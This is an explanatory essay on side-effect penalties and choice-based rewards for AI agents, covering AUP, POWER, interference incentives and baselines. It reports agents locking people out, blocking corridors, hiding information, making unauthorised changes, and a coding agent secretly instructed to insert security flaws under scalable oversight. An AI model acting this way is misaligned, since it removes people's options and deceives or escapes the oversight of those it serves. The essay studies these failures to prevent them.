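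The baseline was an agent trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and no penalty. On the easiest building task, the AUP agent caused 27.8% as many side effects as the baseline. With more green cells in the way, it caused 63% as many and earned less reward. On a building task where yellow cells appeared at random, it caused 39% as many and earned 11% more reward. On the removal task, it still caused about three-quarters as many.

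These figures vary a good deal with the worlds used. In a separate series of runs on the easiest task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects, with 98% of the reward. Most agents were tested on the same small sets of worlds they had trained in. When every episode took place in a new world, side effects increased, though even the worst AUP settings did better than no penalty.

A simpler penalty, which charged the agent for every cell that differed from its starting state, often prevented more side effects but cost more reward. On the task with the yellow cells, that agent usually earned nothing. AUP is more lenient towards changes the agent can undo. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can surely get from either of two states to the other within $k$ steps, the attainable utility of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most

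$$\frac{1-\gamma^k}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At SafeLife's setting of 0.97, the highest possible value of a goal is about 33. The difference can be at most 1 if the agent needs one step each way, and at most about 8.8 if it needs ten. Moving a crate therefore costs little as long as the agent can easily put it back.

### Are the values of different goals correlated?

Turner and his co-authors explain both sets of results in the same way. They suspect that a state which is good for one goal tends to be good for many others, because different goals depend on the same means. For instance, a robot that has broken its equipment is worse at making every kind of widget. Checking a few arbitrary goals would then protect the goal that matters, even if it isn't among them. Without this correlation, they argue, one would expect to draw an enormous number of random goals before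 finding one that resembled "don't have side effects", yet five were enough. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) replaces "don't have side effects" with "the unknown true objective". The experiment doesn't support this stronger claim, since the researchers scored the agents only on their tasks and on one side effect per world.

Five goals may have been enough because pushing the crate into the corner was likely to make at least one goal's best state unreachable. Suppose that the push makes half of all states unreachable, and that for each goal the agent would go to the state with the highest reward and stay there. Each random goal then has a one-half chance of losing its best state, so the chance that at least one of the five does is $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 97%. This explanation requires only that the goals be spread evenly over the states, not that any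 of them resemble a wish to avoid side effects.

A weakness of random goals is that the same calculation can treat breaking a vase and removing a speck of dust as equal losses. Suppose a room has a vase that is either whole or broken and a speck of dust that is either present or gone, and every combination of the two is possible with the agent in any position. Permanently breaking the vase makes half of the states unreachable, and so does permanently removing the dust. Random goals are good at detecting that many states have become unreachable, but what counts as "many" depends on how the AI's model divides up the world, much as the eight shades of paint count for a lot only if the list of goals separates them. Turner and colleagues suggest using somewhat relevant auxiliary goals, such as tasks the agent has already learned with vases or cleaning. This would help, but somebody would again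 have to choose the goals.

Shared means also don't always make goals easier or harder together. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues give the example that going hiking makes it slower to reach the airport, so becoming more able to pursue one goal can make another harder. An AUP agent would still be penalized for the change, because the penalty counts both gains and losses, but one goal becoming easier would be no reason to think the other had too.

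The SafeLife results are weaker evidence for correlation than they seem. A single goal worked in a much larger world, but a network had fitted that goal to what the agent saw. When the researchers used a random weighting of the pixels instead, it reduced side effects by 48% on the task with yellow cells but helped only slightly on the others. If any goal could stand in for most others, the random weighting should have done better.

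Using four or eight auxiliary goals also gave worse results than using one, which surprised the researchers. But by their description, the extra goals all came from the same single-number summary, so they were probably near-copies of one another, and the result is weak evidence about whether a varied list helps. Poor learning may partly explain the result, as the researchers found that more complicated auxiliary rewards were harder to learn. They also suggest that the penalty may have happened to guide the agent towards its task, since the agent sometimes learned faster than an agent without the penalty. Both studies infer the correlation from how agents behaved. Comparing the values of many different goals across the same states would test it more directly.

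### Uses in 2025 and 2026

The agents in these experiments learned by trial and error in simple games. Many current agents are instead language models that use software tools, and these also have side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs where the model did what the user asked. The benchmark checks whether the user authorised each change, so it doesn't need to estimate what anyone could still achieve.

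AUP is hard to apply to such agents because it requires a Q-function for every auxiliary goal. Overman and Bayati (2026) identify this limitation and two others in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. AUP also lacks a principled way to choose $\lambda$ and any guarantee about how often harm will occur. Their method keeps AUP's sum of absolute differences from a cautious default action, but replaces the Q-values with scores from reviewers, such as smaller language models. It raises $\lambda$ after a harmful action and lowers it after a safe one. In one test, a coding agent sometimes had secret instructions to insert a security flaw. With a target of 5%, the method accepted flawed code in 5.0% of cases, compared with 55% without oversight, but the share of problems solved fell from 29.0% to 14.3%.

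This is evidence for the form of the penalty but not for the random goals, because a reviewer's opinion of some code does not measure what anyone could achieve. Overman and Bayati also compared their method with ordinary AUP in a gridworld where an agent tries to avoid harming animals whose numbers change with the seasons. In winter, when there were few animals, the agent with a fixed $\lambda$ stood still for up to 33 steps in a row. Both versions caused harm on about 23% of steps, but the adjustable one earned a total reward of 70 and the fixed one 62. The auxiliary goals in this test were not random either, because each was to avoid harming one of eight species.

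*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) handles the choice of $\lambda$ differently, in a theoretical model. It ranks five objectives in strict order, with an AUP-style penalty fourth and the task last, so no task reward, however large, can compensate for a higher penalty.

### POWER

AUP scores an action by the changes it causes. To score a single state, one can average attainable utility over all the goals under consideration. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues call their version of this average POWER. For a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions, it is

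$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[ V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s) \right].$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the attainable utility of state $s$ for reward function $R$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over reward functions drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. The formula subtracts the present state's reward, $R(s)$, because the agent is already there and can't change that reward. A reward of 1 on every later step adds up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ turns the total into an average reward per step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

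The simplest case is an agent that can move in one step to any of $k$ outcomes, each of which it can never leave. Let the reward for each outcome be an independent random number, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. For any given set of rewards, the best policy is to go to the outcome with the highest one, so POWER is the average of the highest of $k$ random numbers. The probability that all $k$ are below some value $x$ is $x^k$, and so

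$$\text{POWER} = \int_0^1 (1 - x^k)\, dx = 1 - \frac{1}{k+1} = \frac{k}{k+1}.$$

POWER is 0.5 with one outcome, 0.67 with two and 0.89 with eight. Adding a second outcome raises it by 0.17, while adding a ninth raises it by only 0.01. POWER also depends on whether the agent can stay in the state it prefers. If the agent can remain in one state or alternate between that state and another, but can't remain in the other, POWER is about 0.58 when the discount factor is close to 1.

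For the person in the earlier example, POWER is 0.67 for the hallway and 0.89 for the paint. The paint still scores higher, but by much less than on the basic score, which was 0.2 for the hallway and 0.8 for the paint. The gap narrows because each reward function gives every outcome some value, so a person who can't have their favourite can settle for the next best. On the basic score, each goal was a wish for exactly one outcome, and anything else was worth nothing. Kreps's formula scores menus in the same way as POWER.

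With independent, equally distributed rewards, POWER ranks these simple menus by the number of outcomes, as Pattanaik and Xu's rule does. The diminishing gains affect the ranking only when an assistant has to weigh probabilities. Suppose it can have two outcomes for certain, or a gamble with a 40% chance of eight outcomes and a 60% chance of one. The gamble offers 3.8 outcomes on average, so it ranks higher by a simple count. It also ranks higher by the logarithm of the count, with 1.2 bits to 1. On POWER, the gamble scores 0.656 and the two certain outcomes score 0.667, so the assistant would choose the certain outcomes.

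How quickly the gains diminish depends on the assumed rewards. If each outcome instead has a 1% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, two outcomes score 0.020 and eight score 0.077. This again makes the paint almost four times as valuable as the hallway, because someone who rarely likes anything gains nearly as much from the eighth option as from the first.

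## The person's abilities as opposed to the AI's

AUP scores an action by how much it changes what the AI could achieve. That often protects other people too, because nobody can use a vase once the AI has smashed it. But an AI and a person in the same house can have different abilities, and an action can take away the person's abilities while leaving the AI's almost intact.

### The locked door

A household robot might lock a door and keep the only key. If a person has ten equally weighted goals and six depend on something behind the door, they can now attain only four goals instead of all ten, so their $M(s)$ falls from 1 to 0.4.

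Locking the door barely changes what the robot can achieve. The robot can unlock or relock it in one step, so by Turner and colleagues' bound the value of each auxiliary goal changes by at most 1. With their discount factor of 0.996, a goal can be worth up to 250. If the auxiliary goals are worth 240 on average and $\lambda$ is 0.67, locking the door reduces the robot's task reward by less than 0.003.

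The robot could receive a larger penalty for handing over the key than for keeping it. If the person then kept the door locked, the robot could no longer get through and would be less able to achieve many of its auxiliary goals. Relative reachability fails in the same way, because a robot with the key can still reach both sides of the door.

### What a measure of the person needs

To score the person's abilities, one has to replace the AI's value functions with the person's:

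$$M_H(s) = \sum_g w_g \, V_g(s;\, \pi_g, \pi_{AI}).$$

Here $\pi_g$ is how the person would act if they pursued goal $g$, and $\pi_{AI}$ is how the AI will behave from now on.

Which goals a person could achieve depends on which actions they can take. A robot that can lift a heavy crate would wrongly count everything behind the crate as within the person's reach if it judged by its own strength. The person's options also depend on what they know. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, give the example of someone changing your password. The account is intact and you can still type, but you can't get in because you don't know the new password. Skill matters too, and an assistant can affect it slowly. Klassen and colleagues mention the worry that people will lose their know-how as they delegate more tasks to machines. A measure that treats the person's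 skills as fixed would miss this loss.

The AI's future behaviour belongs in the formula because it is part of the person's surroundings. The person loses very little if the robot with the key opens the door whenever they ask, but loses six goals if it never does, even though the positions of the door and the key are the same in both cases. Including the AI's behaviour makes the calculation partly circular, since the AI is choosing the behaviour that the score takes as given.

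### Rewarding an AI for what others can still do

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues avoid the circularity by splitting events into two stages. The AI finishes its task first, and only then do the others act. The AI receives its ordinary task reward $r_1$ at every step, multiplied by a number $\alpha_1$. When it reaches a final state $s'$, it also receives

$$\gamma \, \alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s').$$

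Each $V$ is a value function that another agent might have, $P(V)$ is its probability, and $\alpha_2$ is a "caring coefficient" that sets how much other agents count. The value functions can represent several people, or several things that one person might want.

Besides belonging to someone else, these value functions differ from those in AUP because they give the reward that others will collect by following their own fixed policies, which may not be the best ones. The bonus therefore measures how well others will do under those policies, and an option that nobody would use adds nothing to it. This makes it closer to a measure of welfare than of ability. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also propose a variant that is closer to a measure of ability. It gives the AI credit for each skill that others could start to use from the final state, weighted by how likely they are to try.

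They consider three ways to combine the value functions, and illustrate them with a doll that several agents want to play with. An AI that maximises the average leaves the doll close to most of the others. An AI that maximises the worst case puts the doll where the furthest agent's walk is as short as possible. The third version replaces $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, so the AI loses reward for lowering any of the value functions but gains none for raising them. This AI leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would harm one of the agents.

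A simulated workshop provides a close match to the locked door. Two agents each have to make a box in a factory that they can enter only with a key, and there is just one key. In one experiment both were present at once, so the AI received a share of the other agent's reward as it came in. With $\alpha_1 = 1$, the results fell into three ranges:

| Weight on the other agent | What the AI does | AI's reward | Other agent's reward |
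|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/90 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| between 1/90 and 1 | uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 |
| above 1 | lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 |

The AI loses 1 by returning the key and spares the other agent a loss of 90, so returning it is worthwhile once the weight exceeds 1/90. By going second, the AI loses 8 and spares the other agent a loss of 8, so the next change comes at a weight of 1. A very small concern for the other agent is enough to prevent nearly all of the damage here, if the AI knows what the other agent needs.

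Giving more weight to other people can still leave one of them worse off, because a sum over several people can rise while one of them loses an option. In another example, three agents are walking to an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. If the AI gives the owner a weight of 0, it crosses the garden, and at a weight of 1 it goes around. At a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer path as well.

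In a later version of the work, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested whether it matters whose abilities the AI considers. They compared their bonus, which was based on how well the next agent could do its task, with one of the same form based on how well the AI itself could do that task. The setting was a shared kitchen. In one scenario, an AI with no bonus left the fridge open, which spoiled the food that the next agent needed. Either bonus prevented this, because the two agents had the same abilities. When their abilities differed, the bonus based on the next agent's abilities was sometimes better at preventing harm.

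In nearly all of these tests, however, the AI already knew the other agent's value function. The experiments show that an AI can act on such information, but they don't test the harder case in which it has to consider many things the person might want. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain a realistic distribution over those possibilities. They also note that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, so someone has to decide how to weigh one agent's points against another's. And an AI that expects a large deduction at the end may have a reason never to finish.

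### What the person can't see

The kitchen tests assumed that the next agent could see everything relevant. Klassen and colleagues instead modeled a person who can't see inside closed cupboards or watch what the robot does, so how the person acts depends on what they have observed. The value function becomes $V(h, s)$, where $h$ is the history of the person's observations and $s$ is the true state of the world.

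In the first three tests, the robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, cooks a meal, and puts everything away. It doesn't know which of the two the person will need. In the fourth, the robot can knock over a warning sign on a wet floor. In the last, it can leave a cupboard open, revealing food that the person can't tell has expired. Klassen and colleagues compared a robot that took the person's limited view into account with one that assumed the person saw everything and one that ignored the person. The table gives the extra cost to the person.

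| Situation | Limited view | Assumes full view | Ignores the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the dishes | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs the dishes, tries only one cupboard | 0 | 0 | cannot finish |
| Wet floor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Expired food | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The first and third rows describe the same misplaced dishes. A person who will look in a second cupboard loses 7 points, while one who won't cannot finish. A measure that assumed everyone searches perfectly would give both people the same score.

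The robot's success with the expired food is less reassuring, because the robot protects the person by closing the cupboard so that they never learn about the food. Telling them the food had expired would have served them better, but the robot had no way to do so. If an AI's reward depends on what the person will do with their knowledge, the AI can have a reason to keep them ignorant whenever it expects them to use the knowledge badly.

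Klassen and colleagues hand-wrote the policies the robot considered possible, so it didn't have to learn how people behave. In the third test, the robot was wrong about how the person would search, but putting everything back in its original place worked anyway. The researchers point out that their reward discourages false beliefs only when they make the person do worse.

### When the AI has goals of its own

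In most of the experiments so far, the AI finished its task before anyone else acted. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulated a person who has to live alongside an AI that pursues its own goals. They began by training a "human" agent on many random reward functions, while the AI moved at random. They then fixed the human's policies and trained the AI to do as well as possible on its own random reward functions with the human present. The human's POWER is

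$$\text{POWER}_H(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}\left[V_H(s;\, \pi_H, \pi_A) - R_H(s)\right],$$

where $\pi_H$ is the policy the human learned beforehand, $\pi_A$ is the AI's policy, and the average is over both agents' reward functions. This is the earlier formula for POWER with the AI's behaviour added and without the assumption that the human acts optimally.

The two agents moved through a maze of 31 squares, and their reward functions were statistically independent. Harris and simonsdsuo calculated both agents' POWER for every pair of positions, then the correlation between the agents' values. A negative correlation means that positions that give the AI more POWER tend to give the human less.

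| Planning horizon | Agents can share a square | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| Short ($\gamma = 0.1$) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long ($\gamma = 0.99$) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

When the agents could share a square and had short horizons, the human's POWER in one position was 0.680 with the AI next to it in a corridor. It fell to 0.653 with the AI at a junction, where the AI had more moves.

The AI's position matters, even though neither agent can get in the other's way, because each random reward function assigns a separate number to every pair of positions. Whenever the AI moves, the human faces a completely new set of rewards. Few human goals are like this, since someone who wants to be in the kitchen seldom minds which square the robot is standing on. If each agent's rewards had depended only on its own position, neither could have affected the other, and the correlation would have been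 zero.

The results with blocking are more relevant to people. With short horizons, both agents do badly when they are next to each other, so they share an interest in keeping apart, which weakens the conflict. With a long horizon, the AI's POWER is highest where it can trap the human in a dead-end corridor, blocking the way out as a locked door would, and the human's POWER is much lower there. This pattern appeared rather suddenly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

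Some of the human's loss occurs because it can't adapt. It learned its policies while the AI moved at random, and it can't learn to leave the corridor before the AI arrives. The correlations also measure only whether the two agents' POWER rises and falls together, not how much POWER the AI takes away. Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as examples rather than a systematic study. They add that the correlation is 1 when both agents have identical goals, so the same AI in the same maze can hinder or help the human depending on its goals.

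### Interfering with other people's choices

An AI that earns reward for keeping goals achievable has a reason to stop anyone from making them unachievable. Krakovna and colleagues studied this problem using a measure of the AI's own abilities, but it arises just as easily when the measure is of the person's abilities.

In this method, the AI expects to receive an unknown second task when it finishes the first, and every state of the world is equally likely to be the second task's goal. If reaching goal $i$ would take the AI $N_i$ steps, the goal is worth $\gamma^{N_i}$, and the AI receives a bonus proportional to the average over all goals. Breaking a vase lowers the bonus because it makes every later task that needs the vase impossible.

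If an AI gets a bonus for the goals it could still achieve, letting someone eat their dinner reduces that bonus. Suppose a world has only two states, meal uneaten and meal eaten, and each is a possible goal with a weight of 0.5. While the meal is uneaten, the AI could achieve either goal, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the average is 0.995. Once someone has eaten the meal, the AI can achieve only one of the goals, and the average falls to 0.5. The bonus alone therefore gives the AI a reason to depart from the baseline by keeping the person from eating, which Krakovna and colleagues call an *interference incentive*. In this example, the AI has such a reason unless the eaten meal is at least 100 times as likely to be the goal as the uneaten one.

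Their remedy is to run the baseline policy in a simulated copy of the world from the starting state. After $T$ steps, they compare how long goal $i$ would take from the AI's actual state, $N_i$, and from the simulated one, $N_i'$. The AI then gets credit for the slower of the two:

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i, N_i')}\right].$$

If the AI could reach a goal in three steps but would have needed five by default, the goal counts as five steps away. If the goal would have been impossible by default, it counts for nothing. The AI therefore gains nothing by saving a meal that someone would have eaten by default.

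In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible outcome, this removes the interference incentive completely. The larger of $N_i$ and $N_i'$ can never be smaller than $N_i'$, so no policy can earn a larger bonus than the baseline policy does. The proof does not hold when outcomes depend on chance. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase one time in ten. The AI should not interfere when the person would break the vase, and should avoid breaking it itself when the person would not. To do both, it would have to know what would have happened this time, which is possible in a simulation but usually not in the real world.

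The method was tested in gridworlds, including the one with sushi on a conveyor belt. In the others, the AI can break a vase or trap boxes. The table shows the average number of interferences or side effects per episode for AIs that learned exact values from a sample of ten future tasks.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
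| For future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Collecting a coin is irreversible, so in the last world the second bonus gives the AI no reason to spare the boxes. The exact method ran out of memory with three coins. A neural network that estimated the values could handle that world, but it caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an AI without a bonus. In the sushi world, the baseline reduced the network's interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode.

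The baseline stops the AI from taking the person's food, but it does nothing about the locked door, because the method still counts the steps that the AI would need. One can apply the same idea to the person by giving credit for each goal up to the level it would have had in a baseline state $b$:

$$\sum_g w_g \min\big(V_g(s),\, V_g(b)\big),$$

where $V_g$ now measures the person's ability. This is the third bonus from *Be Considerate*, with the starting state replaced by any baseline one likes.

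### Baselines for a person

Suppose that in the morning a person is able to achieve eight of their ten goals. A shop closes at noon, so with no robot in the house, six would still be achievable by evening. A robot that stood idle in the hallway all day would block two more, leaving four. The actual robot does some chores and moves partly out of the way, leaving five. That is three fewer than in the morning, one more than with an idle robot, and one fewer than with no robot.

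The starting state is the easiest of these baselines to observe, and Klassen and colleagues suggest it for a robot that should avoid harm without seeking to help. But measuring against it makes the AI responsible for the shop's closing and for everything the person decides. Someone who spends their savings on a house then has fewer options in many respects, and an AI that loses reward for this has a reason to prevent the purchase.

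Comparison with an inactive AI removes that reason if the person would have bought the house anyway. If they bought it on the AI's advice, the baseline doesn't include the purchase, so the AI loses reward for options the person gave up willingly. The designer also has to choose when the inactivity begins. AUP's stepwise baseline starts from the latest state, so once the robot has locked the door, a locked door is the default. Even if the penalty measured the person's abilities, the robot would have no further reason to unlock it.

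Krakovna and colleagues make the same point with an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under a stepwise penalty that accounts for future effects, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, even if it closes the door afterwards, so it has no reason to close it. If the comparison starts from the beginning, when the vase was safe, closing the door reduces the penalty. They therefore recommend starting from the beginning, although this can lead an agent to undo the result of its own task, as in the earlier example of the rescued vase. To prevent this, they suggest rewarding the agent for every state in which the task remains done, so that it loses reward by undoing the task.

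An absent AI is different from an inactive one, because a robot that has switched itself off can still be blocking the hallway or holding the key. The difference grows with time. After ten years with a robot that cooks, a person may no longer know how to. They would struggle to make dinner if the robot did nothing, and compared with that, each meal it cooks looks like a large gain in what they can do. But if they had never had the robot, they might have kept up the skill or found someone else to help. A criterion called non-obstruction uses this kind of comparison to test, for each goal, whether the person would do worse with the AI switched on than if nobody had switched it on.

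The robot's absence is the more informative baseline for someone deciding whether to have the robot at all, but the robot can't observe that baseline. It would have to estimate what the person would have learned, bought and arranged over ten years without it, and a low estimate of their ability to cope alone would make its help look better.

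## Helping by increasing another agent's choice

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues gave their AI a task of its own and added a bonus for how well others could do afterwards. Franzmeyer and colleagues gave their helper no task of its own. It earns reward only for the amount of choice open to another agent, which they call the *leader*, and it never finds out what the leader is trying to do. The reward depends on how much choice the leader has now, not on a comparison with a baseline. The helper therefore gains by giving the leader options it lacked at the start, but it can also gain by stopping the leader from giving up options.

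### Three estimates of choice

The leader's *discrete choice* is the number of different states it could be in after $n$ steps, where $n$ is the horizon:

$$DC_n(s_t) = \big|\{\, s : P(S_{t+n} = s \mid s_t) > 0 \,\}\big|.$$

On an open grid where the leader can move in four directions or stand still, it can reach 5 states at a horizon of 1 and 13 at a horizon of 2. In the middle of a corridor one square wide, the numbers are 3 and 5. In a large world the states are hard to count, and the count ignores how likely each one is.

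*Entropic choice* takes likelihood into account. It is the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps, which measures in bits how hard that state is to predict:

$$EC_n(s_t) = -\sum_s P(S_{t+n} = s \mid s_t)\, \log_2 P(S_{t+n} = s \mid s_t).$$

Four equally likely states give 2 bits of entropy. If the leader will be in one of them with probability 0.97 and in each of the others with probability 0.01, the entropy is 0.24 bits. Entropic choice cannot exceed the logarithm of discrete choice, and the two are equal only when all reachable states are equally likely.

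*Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action, so the helper only has to estimate how the leader acts in each state. It equals entropic choice at a horizon of 1 if each action leads with certainty to a state that no other action leads to.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice measure as simpler to compute than empowerment because it depends only on the other agent's states, not its actions. That is true of discrete and entropic choice, but immediate choice depends only on actions, which causes much of the trouble described below.

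### One goal for every state

Discrete choice is a goal-ensemble measure. Let each of the $N$ states of the world be a goal with weight $1/N$, and let $V_g(s)$ be 1 if the leader could be in state $g$ after $n$ steps and 0 otherwise. Then

$$M(s) = \sum_g \frac{1}{N} V_g(s) = \frac{DC_n(s)}{N}.$$

Dividing by $N$ doesn't change which state scores higher, so discrete choice is Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule applied to states of the world instead of items on a menu. If each shade of paint and each visit leads to one distinct state, discrete choice ranks the paint above the hallway, 8 states to 2.

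Relative reachability also has one goal per state, but a goal loses value gradually as it becomes slower or less certain to reach. Discrete choice counts each state either fully or not at all. At a horizon of 3, a state three steps away counts in full, but one four steps away doesn't count. A state that the leader would reach one time in a thousand also counts in full. Heitzig and Potham's sum of $V_g(s)^{\zeta}$ turns into this kind of count as $\zeta$ approaches 0, but they chose values of $\zeta$ above 1.

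A count of reachable states also doesn't depend on whether the leader knows how to reach them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues repeat the observation that randomly reassigning the keys of an assistive interface doesn't change how much information a command carries about the next state. It doesn't change discrete choice either, because some key still leads to each state, but the user no longer knows which one. Their ability to achieve a particular goal would fall sharply, so a measure that modelled their mistakes would also fall.

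Entropic choice reflects achievability even less closely. A state with probability $p$ adds $-p \log_2 p$ to the entropy, an amount that is largest when $p$ is about 0.37 and falls to zero when $p$ is 1. A leader who is certain to reach the state it wants therefore has an entropic choice of zero.

### Separating the leader's choice from the helper's

The leader's future also depends on what the helper does. Suppose the leader always walks towards a door, and the helper opens it half the time at random. The leader ends up outside with probability one half, so the entropy of its position is 1 bit, even though it doesn't control which outcome occurs. Without a correction, a helper could earn reward just by behaving unpredictably.

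Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore condition the estimate on the helper's own actions. If $b_t$ is the helper's action at time $t$, entropic choice becomes

$$EC_n(s_t) = H(S_{t+n} \mid s_t, b_t, \dots, b_{t+n-1}),$$

where $H$ is entropy. Once we know whether the helper opened the door, we know where the leader will be, so the random helper earns nothing. If the helper always leaves the door open and the leader walks through it half the time, the full bit remains.

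Discrete choice needs the same correction. Suppose there are five squares behind each of two doors, and the helper can open only one door at a time. Counting across all the helper's possible actions would include all ten squares, but the leader can reach only the five behind the door that the helper opens. Immediate choice needs no correction if the two agents act at the same time, because the leader's action can't depend on the helper's.

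This deals with randomness from the helper but not from other sources. When a person slides on an icy path, their position is highly unpredictable, and entropic choice counts that unpredictability as freedom. *Empowerment* excludes such noise. Entropic choice equals empowerment only when each action has a deterministic outcome and the leader's behaviour makes those outcomes equally likely.

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) reports two simulations that show a benefit and a risk of rewarding unpredictable states. The agent earns reward for the entropy of its own actions and, with an adjustable weight, for the entropy of the states that follow. In one simulation, it can open or close a fence that confines its pet, which wanders at random. The agent left the fence open about half the time when state entropy had no weight, and almost all the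 time when state entropy counted as much as action entropy. In the other simulation, one room moves the agent to a random neighbouring square whatever action it takes. A larger weight on state entropy made the agent more attracted to this room, although more far-sighted agents spent less time there because they could not rely on finding food. State entropy was high both when the pet had access to more space and when the agent lost control of its movements.

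### The door and the dead end

Franzmeyer and colleagues first tested their helper in small gridworlds, with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. In one gridworld, the helper can open a door for the leader, and in another it can block a dead-end corridor.

The helper blocked the corridor when its horizon was short and its discount factor was high. The horizon is how many of the leader's steps each estimate of choice covers, and the discount factor sets how much weight the helper gives to the leader's future choice.

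A simplified calculation shows how the combination can go wrong. Suppose the leader stands in a room at the mouth of a corridor, wants something at the far end, and will stay there once it has gone in. At a horizon of 1, its discrete choice is 5 at the mouth and about 3 on every step in the corridor. If the helper stands in the way, the leader has only 4 squares available, but it has them for as long as it keeps trying to get in. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the helper earns

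$$5 + \frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{for letting the leader in, and} \quad \frac{4}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{for blocking it.}$$

Blocking the leader gives the helper a higher reward whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. At 0.9, the reward is 40 for blocking and 32 for letting the leader in. A blocked leader never reaches its goal, but the helper cannot infer that this matters.

A longer horizon removes the problem in this example. If the room has 20 squares and the corridor has 5, a leader with 12 steps can reach any of the 25 squares from anywhere, except the one the helper occupies. The leader then loses no options by entering the corridor, because it has time to come back out, but it loses five squares if the helper blocks the corridor.

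That solution works only for choices the leader can reverse. Eating a meal can't be reversed, so without a baseline, a helper that maximises discrete choice would still have a reason to stop someone from eating, however long the helper's horizon.

AvE, an earlier method from Yuqing Du and colleagues, also works without knowing the person's goal. It rewards an assistant for how varied a person's final states would be if the person moved at random. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Myers and colleagues write that AvE gets excellent results in certain settings but does not necessarily enable people to achieve their goals.

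### Foraging and tag

In two larger games, Franzmeyer and colleagues used immediate choice, which doesn't require predicting the leader's state many steps ahead. In *level-based foraging*, agents collect food on a grid, and they can collect some of the food only if they stand beside it together. In *tag*, pursuers chase the leader and the helpers can protect it.

Franzmeyer and colleagues report that, in all their environments, helpers trained without knowing the leader's goal performed about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. This is a strong result, since the helpers' reward had no terms for food or pursuers.

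The leader, however, was a trained program, not a human. How varied a program's actions are depends partly on how its designers trained it. A person may hesitate, change their mind or resent a helper that keeps rearranging their surroundings. The experiments show that increasing choice can help an agent that pursues a fixed reward in a game, but they don't show that it would help a person at home.

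### People with firm aims

Suppose a person can take one path to the doctor or another to a friend. They have an appointment, so they value reaching the doctor at 1 and the friend at 0. If they are Boltzmann-rational with $\beta = 2$, they head for the doctor with probability 0.88 and their immediate choice is 0.53 bits. If they choose more carefully, with $\beta = 5$, the probability rises to 0.993 and their immediate choice falls to 0.06 bits. If they don't mind where they go, their immediate choice is 1 bit. The person has the same options in every case, and only the strength of their preference and the care they take differ.

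The opposite error occurs when every action is equally bad. A person locked in a room might have five possible actions, none of which will get them out. They have no reason to prefer any of them, so they choose at random, and their immediate choice is 2.32 bits, the maximum for five actions.

A helper rewarded for increasing immediate choice could exploit this by locking the doctor's office, the option the person values most. Neither path would then lead to anything the person values, so they would have no reason to prefer one to the other. For the person with $\beta = 2$, immediate choice would rise from 0.53 bits to 1 bit, while the average value of what they get would fall from 0.88 to 0.

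In tag, low entropy may signal danger. A leader with a pursuer close behind has only one good direction to run, whereas a leader that the helpers have protected can wander anywhere. Rewarding immediate choice would then tend to keep the leader safe. But low entropy would be a good sign for a leader one step away from something it badly wants.

Firm aims affect entropic choice in the same way if the probabilities come from the leader's actual behaviour. If the person almost always goes to the doctor, they will almost always be on the way there a few steps later. A designer could avoid this by calculating entropic choice for an imaginary leader that moves at random. The result would describe the surroundings more than the person, much as a count does.

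Discrete choice avoids the problem as long as the leader has a nonzero chance of taking each available action, as a Boltzmann-rational leader always does. For a leader that never makes mistakes, the count would have to cover every action it can take, because counting only the actions it would take could leave a single state.

Immediate choice also depends on what the helper knows. Suppose the person with $\beta = 5$ goes to the doctor on half of all days and to the friend on the others. A helper that can't tell which kind of day it is sees each path chosen half the time, and credits the person with 1 bit. Once it learns that the visits alternate daily, it credits them with only 0.06 bits, even though the person has lost nothing. This is awkward for a method meant to help people whose goals are unknown, since an assistant that lives with someone for years will learn much about their habits.

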